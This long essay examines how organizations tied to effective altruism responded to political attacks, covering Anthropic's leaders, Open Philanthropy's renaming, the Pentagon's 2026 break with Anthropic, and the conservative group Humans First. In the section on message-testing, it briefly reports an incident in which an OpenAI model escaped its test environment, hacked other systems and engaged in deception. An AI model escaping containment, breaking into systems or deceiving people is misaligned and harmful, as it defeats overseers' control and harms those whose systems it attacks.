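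## How organizations distanced themselves from effective altruism

By 2025, several organizations that opponents tied to effective altruism were putting some distance between themselves and the movement. Anthropic's leaders said they did not identify with it, the movement's largest grantmaker changed its name, and others looked for new donors, stressed their independence or changed how they talked about AI. Some had reasons unrelated to the attacks. The simplest way to judge whether the distance helped is to check whether later critics still made the connection, but this test is biased toward finding that it failed, because organizations that critics forgot about would not appear in later hostile articles.

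### Anthropic's leaders and the label

Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had "quietly hired" Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The company had not announced the hire, but Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. When Wired asked Amodei about effective altruism soon afterward, she said, "I don't identify with that terminology," and called it "a bit of an outdated term." Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization."

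Some effective altruists found these answers absurd. A March 2025 post on the movement's forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, listed the evidence against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had shared a group house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The post also cited early investments in the company by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried.

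The movement also had ties to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can exercise significant control over Anthropic. Of the trust's three members at the time, Zach Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism and Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell. The third, Kanika Bahl, ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Bahl's tie is the weakest, since a global health executive can accept GiveWell's money without being an effective altruist.

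Daniela Amodei's statement about herself is easier to defend than Askell's statement about the company. A person can share a movement's ideas and have friends in it without joining, though one commenter found a 2017 wedding website on which the couple apparently said they were "excited about effective altruism." Other commenters thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that many colleagues do too, and that the movement influences the company far more than almost any other large company, though far less than it influences EA organizations. The employee pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with effective altruism. Amodei later gave a magazine a more careful answer, comparing herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology but isn't affiliated with it.

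The denials did not stop others from associating Anthropic with EA. At most, they got the company's side into neutral coverage. In September 2026, Scribner presented the leaders' position alongside Time's report of EA ties. That same week, the critic Émile Torres (2026) called the company "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies were soon trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism."

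### A new name for Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), written by Coefficient Giving's communications director, outsiders saw the organization as synonymous with Good Ventures, even though it increasingly worked with other donors, and confused it with better-known organizations. The word "open" also fit less well than it had in 2014, when the founders chose the name. The organization then published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, a practice it gave up as it grew.

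The leadership team debated whether to change the name in February 2025 and decided to do so only if it found one it loved. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient," a number that multiplies whatever it is paired with. "Co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for an "unusual focus on cost-effectiveness."

Neither the director's account nor the essay that chief executive Alexander Berger published the same day mentions effective altruism. The stated reason is believable, because Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures had more than doubled since 2024. Still, anyone reviewing the organization's image in those years would have known about Politico's series and the attacks that followed.

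Berger has acknowledged the connection when asked. In September 2026 he told Smith that the EA label had "a lot of baggage" and had taken "a lot of reputational hits," but that the movement's goal of using reason and evidence to help others was still "pretty core" to Coefficient Giving's work. He added that many of his staff came from outside the movement, and that Coefficient Giving funded much of the movement's infrastructure. His position is easier to defend than Daniela Amodei's first answer, because a reporter who looks up the grants will find what he has already admitted.

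Coefficient Giving's new website replaces one central grants database with a page of featured grants for each cause, and names only the donors who consent. The organization presents this as a way for donors to join funds for particular causes, but it also makes grants harder to trace, which is awkward for a funder that opponents accuse of hiding its influence. InfluenceWatch, the conservative database, objected that the announcement did not acknowledge Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Cari Tuna had formed at the end of 2024.

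Reporters and opponents continued to link the funder to effective altruism after it became Coefficient Giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's coverage of the new name listed "the effective altruism community" among the causes the funder had supported. Ten months later, Scribner described it as "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving." In 2026, the Bull Moose Project counted all of Coefficient's grants as EA money, and David Sacks was still attacking organizations linked to effective altruism. If the change had been meant to end the association, it would have failed, but it may have done better at explaining to donors that the organization is not just Good Ventures.

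### New donors

Adding donors is a more substantial change than a new name because it can reduce an organization's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving set up a ten-person partnerships team and invited inquiries from anyone looking to give over $250,000 a year. Berger said the reason was that most very rich people give away little of their wealth, partly because they aren't confident of finding outstanding opportunities. He wrote that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5%.

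At first, this did little for AI groups. The two shared funds that Berger cited as models had raised $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. Coefficient Giving also offers lists of suggested grants in areas that especially need a wider range of funders, and donors can support these grants under their own names. A conservative donor could use such a list to fund a conservative AI group without giving Moskovitz's critics something new to attack.

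However, the largest new donors may strengthen the association with effective altruism. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives," many of whom became very rich when the company went public in November 2026. The next day the British site UnHerd published Kathleen Stock's column *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026). Torres had already warned that the share sale would bring the movement "billions and billions of dollars." An AI group that replaced half its Good Ventures money with gifts from Anthropic's founders would have more diverse donors, but opponents could still criticize its ties to effective altruism in much the same way.

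### Horizon's claim of independence

The Horizon Institute stressed its rules about donors. In November 2023, weeks after Politico's first article about its fellows, its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon had a written policy of working independently from donors and would refuse money from anyone who seemed to want "specific policy outcomes." That would exclude a company trying to pass a particular bill, but not a philanthropy that wants more people in government who worry about catastrophic risk, which was the main suspicion about Open Philanthropy.

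Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy's launch grants provided only "some runway" and that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Tax filings compiled by Grantable show some progress toward that, with eleven grantmakers giving Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures supplied 39% of this money. But nearly half the total came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from other people, so the filings do not show who most of the donors were or how much of the remaining money also came originally from Moskovitz and Tuna.

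The Washington Examiner still called Horizon an "Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit" in a headline two years after the interview. Zwetsloot's assurances did not change how critics described Horizon, but they may have helped a congressional office that wanted a fellow answer objections.

### Security and American leadership

Some organizations began talking less about existential risk and more about security or competition with China. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering in October 2025, Amodei replied that the company wanted to "maintain America's lead in AI" and believed the Trump administration shared that goal. He said he was correcting inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, while 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* called the statement "clearly designed to calm investors."

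Anthropic had not changed its language for every audience. Jack Clark had just published a speech in which he described himself as "deeply afraid." Coefficient Giving's announcement was more consistent in its wording. Berger wrote of "AI safety and security" and "unprecedented risks," and never used the word "existential."

The narrower language is sometimes more accurate. Olvera, the former diplomat, writes that most people she knows in the field work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and the evasion of export controls, and that many would rather not be called "AI safety." Someone who studies chip smuggling can accurately describe the work as national security. An advocate who cares mainly about extinction but mentions only China is taking a bigger risk, because an old talk or blog post can reveal that main concern.

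It is hard to tell whether the new vocabulary would have protected Anthropic. According to Forlini, Dario Amodei was again warning loudly about AI by the time Trump's allies went after him in September 2026, so they were responding at least partly to those warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI was giving similar warnings, but the allies built a campaign around Amodei, which suggests that his company's history with the administration mattered too.

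### People who call themselves "EA adjacent"

Individuals have dropped the label for several reasons. Some now call themselves "EA adjacent," which the title of the forum post *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* attributes to trauma over Bankman-Fried's FTX. One commenter on the post suggested that people also fear seeming biased, just as a Yankees fan who predicts that the Yankees will win the World Series is less convincing than someone who merely follows baseball. Another wanted to get away from racism and sympathy for far-right views within the movement. A commenter on *Neel Nanda's quick takes* left because the movement had gone "from tuberculosis to transhumanism," and said the decision had nothing to do with FTX.

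Others have tried to keep the movement but drop its name. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name* cites the writer Matthew Yglesias as saying that some influential members wanted to use only the initials "EA." The post calls this a poor solution because using one name for such different causes confuses people, and the initials still stand for the same words.

Dropping the label probably protects people whom reporters have no reason to investigate. It protects prominent people less, because opponents look at their jobs, grants and old speeches. Fox News used Jason Matheny's 2017 talk to effective altruists against him eight years later, and OpenAI's lawyers could ask about Helen Toner's former employer regardless of what she called herself.

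### Whether to leave, defend or explain the label

Organizations that acknowledge their EA ties give opponents something to quote. One commenter on the Anthropic post warned that once policymakers learn that effective altruists expect to benefit from the company's wealth, the movement will have to prove that each of its proposals is free of that influence. This is hard to do in a technical field that changes quickly. Denying the ties is also risky, because if someone checks, the organization can be criticized for the denial as well as the ties. The post's writer said Anthropic's evasiveness about easily verified facts made it harder to trust the company on higher-stakes questions.

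One argument for keeping a distance from effective altruism doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Bankman-Fried made the movement part of his public image, and it suffered when his company collapsed. A scandal at Anthropic would do the movement less harm if the company had never claimed to represent it.

Those who want members to defend the label reply that organizations are using up a shared resource, because they recruit staff and raise money through a movement that will lose support if they never credit it. They also say that each respectable person who avoids the name leaves it more closely associated with Bankman-Fried. Another commenter argued that "the best optics are honesty, earnestness, and candor," and that people who have left should say they used to belong and explain what changed. This commenter thought hardly anyone cared about effective altruism except its members and bad-faith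 critics. Someone else replied that many people in the AI industry did care, partly because they believed effective altruists had staged a coup at OpenAI. Neither had data, and congressional staff, whose opinion would matter most in Washington, may not resemble either group.

In October 2026, as the administration and the press singled out effective altruism, Olvera worried that much of the movement "isn't speaking up." This leaves the people most certain of doom to represent everyone else. In response, Olvera listed achievements that have little to do with AI, including an estimated 340,000 lives saved through GiveWell and early money for the campaign to build more housing. Such a list can correct the impression that effective altruists care only about AI, but officials can accept all of it and still object to the movement's AI policies.

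Andy Masley, who helped build the effective altruism network in Washington, thinks people stay silent about the movement because they fear that praising its ideas means vouching for everyone who holds them (*3 thoughts on effective altruist communication*, 2026). He wants to drop the notion of an EA "community" and defend the ideas openly, including the strange ones. He is impatient with writers who insist that effective altruists "just want to do good," since critics are objecting to a much larger set of beliefs about ethics, animals and AI.

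Masley's advice suits a writer better than a Washington nonprofit, because a writer can defend an idea without answering for others who believe it, while a nonprofit's critics ask who paid for its work and where its staff came from. The left also attacks effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mocked the administration's feud with the movement, but the article's subtitle called effective altruism a justification for an "antisocial oligarchy" in Silicon Valley. A group that plays down its EA donors to reassure Republicans may therefore have to explain them to Democrats.

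## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By September the department had moved most of its classified AI work to other companies. Two federal courts have examined the government's reasons, so there is better evidence about the cause of this loss than about most others that people blame on ties to effective altruism. That evidence suggests that the contract dispute and Anthropic's public defiance mattered more than effective altruism did.

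### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed the agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users some activities that it forbade other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

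That fall the department demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address," so a promise to obey the law would not prevent them. *AI vs. the pentagon*, published in the newsletter jasmi.news, cites reporting that the two sides finally split over a plan to analyze bulk commercial data on Americans.

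The department also had a practical objection. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who said both limits had a large gray area and that negotiating each use with a supplier was unworkable. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could dislike that arrangement regardless of the supplier's philosophy. But Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or shut the model off, so the limits existed only in the contract.

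Distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which made him doubt that the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he did not object to that use.

### The ultimatum

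Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

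President Trump responded the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY," but did not mention effective altruism. About an hour later, Hegseth posted a demand for access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose." He mocked the company's "defective altruism" and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months.

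### What the designation meant and what it cost

A supply-chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because someone might sabotage or tamper with its products. Toropin (2026) called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Hegseth relied on a 2010 law that concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and a broader law from 2018. His post went well beyond the 2010 law, which gave him no power to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

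The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.4% of the $7 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic had reached in 2025. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and McNamee reports that defense technology firms dropped Claude too. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off access within days. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's estimate was right.

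The military could not drop Claude quickly. The model was part of Maven, a Palantir system that helps select and rank targets, and US forces were using it in Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing Claude in Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" of the department's classified work and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He gave no dollar value. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed about a week earlier. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better," though he had led the fight with Anthropic and had reason to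 praise its replacements. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Anthropic would therefore probably have lost some of this work anyway.

### Two courts disagree about the motive

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned disputes under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the rest of the case in California. On August 27 she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and misused the 2010 law.

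The department's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's post. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but government lawyers later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought the government would not have pursued a contract or held those discussions if it really feared sabotage.

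The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. It was enough for the majority that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the department acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term," not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

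The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. In practice, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

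### How much effective altruism mattered

The contract dispute best explains the timing of the break. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth named the penalty Anthropic would face if it rejected the new terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that all three judges on the panel, including Henderson, signed an April order calling Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. Lin objected that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and that the threat came only after the dispute reached the press.

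Politics and wounded pride explain the harshness of the penalty better than a disagreement over terms does. The department could have bought from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the White House after David Sacks's accusations in 2025, and Trump attacked it as left-wing. On March 1, jasmi.news argued that Hegseth did not want to look as though Anthropic could micromanage him and was making an example of the company to frighten others. Lin also concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

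In a memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic because the company favored AI regulation, had held to its limits and had not supported Trump. He also dismissed the safeguards in the department's deal with OpenAI as "safety theater." The memo may have made reconciliation harder, but it is unlikely to have caused the break, because the press published it only after the formal designation.

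There is less evidence that EA ties caused the break. Anthropic already had those ties, though its leaders were playing them down, when Trump's Defense Department signed the July 2025 agreement. In the passages of his memo that Lin's order quotes, Michael complains about Anthropic's terms, its statements to the press and its questions about a military operation, but not about effective altruism. The government's lawyers came closest to raising it when they warned that the company might secretly alter Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments," a worry that could apply to any supplier with strong views.

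The founders' ideas about AI risk, some of which they shared with effective altruists, may also have made Anthropic more willing to refuse. The company told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." But a supplier could oppose mass surveillance without being run by effective altruists. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

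Hegseth used the label to turn a dispute over two contract limits into a question of loyalty. He called Anthropic's position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles," and the department returned to that theme in its posts that September. The label may have helped him justify the penalty to the public, but it hurt the government in Lin's court, where she quoted the line about effective altruism as evidence that he was punishing Anthropic for what it said.

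### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that same night. Sam Altman said the company kept the same two limits, but jasmi.news explains that OpenAI let the Pentagon decide what counted as lawful surveillance or an autonomous weapon. Altman argued that an elected government, not a private company, should make such decisions. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about who would have the final say.

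OpenAI's 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy did not disqualify it as a supplier. But OpenAI had since removed the directors with the best-documented EA ties, and Altman had called Trump "incredible for the country." OpenAI differed from Anthropic in its terms, its politics and its current links to EA, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most.

The department also turned to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. However, Anthropic was not unusually reluctant to work with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

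A better test would be how the Pentagon treated a supplier without EA ties that publicly refused the same two uses. Henderson expected such a company to be in danger too, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### Anthropic's defenders and its public standing

Many of Anthropic's defenders came from outside effective altruism. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, joined a brief and called Hegseth's move "attempted corporate murder." The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government was threatening the free market, according to BCLP, the law firm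 that drafted its brief.

Technology trade associations worried that their members could face the same treatment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticized the appeals court for adding to contractors' uncertainty. These groups could defend a supplier's right to set terms without having an opinion of effective altruism.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

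Effective altruists disagreed about whether Hegseth's attack had helped or hurt them. In the forum thread *Department of War*, one commenter had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that it had "a PR problem with basically half the American political spectrum." A third cautioned against treating Anthropic as a pacifist company, since it objected to autonomous weapons only because the technology was not yet reliable.

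The evidence that the dispute made Anthropic more popular is weak. Days after the break, jasmi.news wrote that Anthropic's principles were winning over users and recruits, and a commenter on the forum thread mentioned a rise in downloads. Neither gave figures. Government lawyers later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had not harmed its reputation, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that the dispute did not deter investors, but they were also buying into a company with some of the world's best AI models.

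## Humans First and other messengers without effective altruist ties

Retired officers, Catholic theologians and libertarians could defend Anthropic in court without anyone mistaking them for effective altruists. Some AI safety advocates want allies like these in the wider debate because they think a warning persuades more people when it comes from someone they already trust. Experiments on other subjects moderately support this theory. The most direct attempt to apply it to AI is a conservative group called Humans First, which grew out of a Center for AI Safety project. Opponents publicized the connection within weeks of the group's launch. Republican politicians who came to the subject on their own had already achieved more, but they mainly wanted to protect children and the powers of the states.

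### Experiments on who delivers a message

Much of the evidence comes from studies of COVID-19 vaccine messaging. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) reports an online experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched an expert present facts, and others watched Trump endorse the vaccine. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. But the two videos made different arguments, so the messenger may not explain the whole effect. Another trial, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. It took place in April 2021, when half of American adults had already had a shot and opinions among the rest had hardened.

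Conservative messengers have had some success on climate change too. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, reports that evangelical students believed more in climate change after a lecture by an evangelical climate scientist. Military messengers made conservatives more concerned, but outside student samples this did not increase their support for climate policy. In a field experiment, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues showed Republicans a month of online videos featuring messengers such as evangelicals and retired military officers, according to The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) describes the experiment's design. Surveys of 1,600 people found that Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points. The researchers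 cautioned that a change in belief does not always lead to support for a policy, and a lobbying group needs that support.

A messenger's party can matter more than their expertise. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a researcher no more than a podcaster, and the framing of the proposal had little effect on them. The messenger's party had more influence than the messenger's occupation or the framing.

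The best experiment on AI varied the messenger's job but not their politics. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read a text saying that AI saves energy and others read one saying that it uses a lot, written by either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points and the negative text lowered it by about 29. The messenger's job affected only one of the many outcomes, the appeal of a fridge with AI. Neither messenger belonged to a party, so the result does not show how Republicans would react to a warning from a fellow conservative.

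*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) comes closer to the problem effective altruists face. In an experiment with 2,144 people, telling participants that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. If people react to advocates in the same way, opponents who convince Republicans that a group is hostile to them can weaken its warnings without rebutting them. The warnings would still have some effect, though, because the chatbot kept most of its persuasive power.

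Advocates have also begun testing their own messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Participants found catastrophe much more plausible in that round. The firm also changed other parts of the script and gave no sample sizes, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a real incident may persuade people more than a better spokesperson would.

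None of these studies compared how Republicans respond to the same warning about AI from an effective altruist and from a conservative. Researchers could test this cheaply. They could also tell some participants that an EA-funded group had lent money to the conservative's organization, which is roughly what happened with Humans First.

### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

Conservatives won their biggest victory on AI before Humans First existed. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that few people noticed the provision until after the House vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known it was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

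Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They praised the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first to attack the provision, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson joined him.

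Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee over a five-year version with some exemptions. The deal fell apart after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to her office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the ban, and it passed 99 to 1. The tally overstates the opposition, since senators could already see the ban would fail. Mark Beall, the former Defense Department official who wanted no association with effective altruism, was by then at a bipartisan advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. He told Woolf it was the first time in recent memory he had seen the tech industry suffer such a defeat.

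The vote left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Republicans who made this possible were mostly defending states' rights and child safety, and nobody has shown that EA donors paid for their campaign. But their success is limited evidence for the value of trusted messengers, because they also had political power. Senators could vote against the bill, and Republican leaders had to listen to 17 of the party's governors.

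That power did not extend to the White House. Toscano and Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Republican leaders failed a second time to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress. Trump then signed an order telling David Sacks and the White House science director to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Blackburn wrote her own large bill, whose title promised to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos." The industry had made much the same complaint about state laws.

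### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, wanted to organize conservatives and disaffected liberals against AI. He considers trying to build a machine greater than the human mind blasphemous. He was never convinced that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought some of the warnings from people he called "doomers" were useful. In the summer of 2025 he began discussing a new group with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

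In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization that became Humans First. The center lent it money to get started. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024.

Humans First was supposed to be nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. The center asked people in AI safety who could lead the right wing, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. Kremer had helped start the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but took no part in the attack.

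NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 people came to a Humans First meeting at a Manhattan church in March. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. Some attendees were engineers at AI companies, and others wanted to know if data centers would raise their electricity bills. The group's main campaign, which was unrelated to extinction, asked politicians to refuse donations from large AI companies and their investors.

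Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay by Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, and called Humans First "a censorship power play." His post got more than 21 million views. Elon Musk of xAI called the essay "troubling."

### Kremer's relaunch and the letter to Trump

A month after the church meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory, but the left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working. Transformer concluded that criticism of the group's origins also seemed to have played a significant role. Both explanations could be true, since Trump distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. Allen left because he still wanted a movement outside the parties. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organization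 and then departed too.

Kremer hired people from Trump's campaigns and his first administration. On May 18 Humans First released a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, asked the president for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. They compared the most powerful models to nuclear systems and aircraft, and complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

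The signers wanted much more than SB 53 requires. Their request for government approval before release resembles the Center for AI Policy's licensing plan. The request was no more modest coming from new messengers, but they gave different reasons for it. The letter warned of bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets, and appealed to American strength.

At least one of the letter's signers came from an older AI safety group. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute alongside Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies and dozens of pastors and local activists. Van Beek's signature shows that the institute supported the letter, but not that it recruited the pastors.

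The White House mostly took the opposite view, and even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. That same week, tech billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The White House still issued orders on the subject in June. Fortune also cited a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Toscano and Stone also found broad support for regulation among Trump voters.

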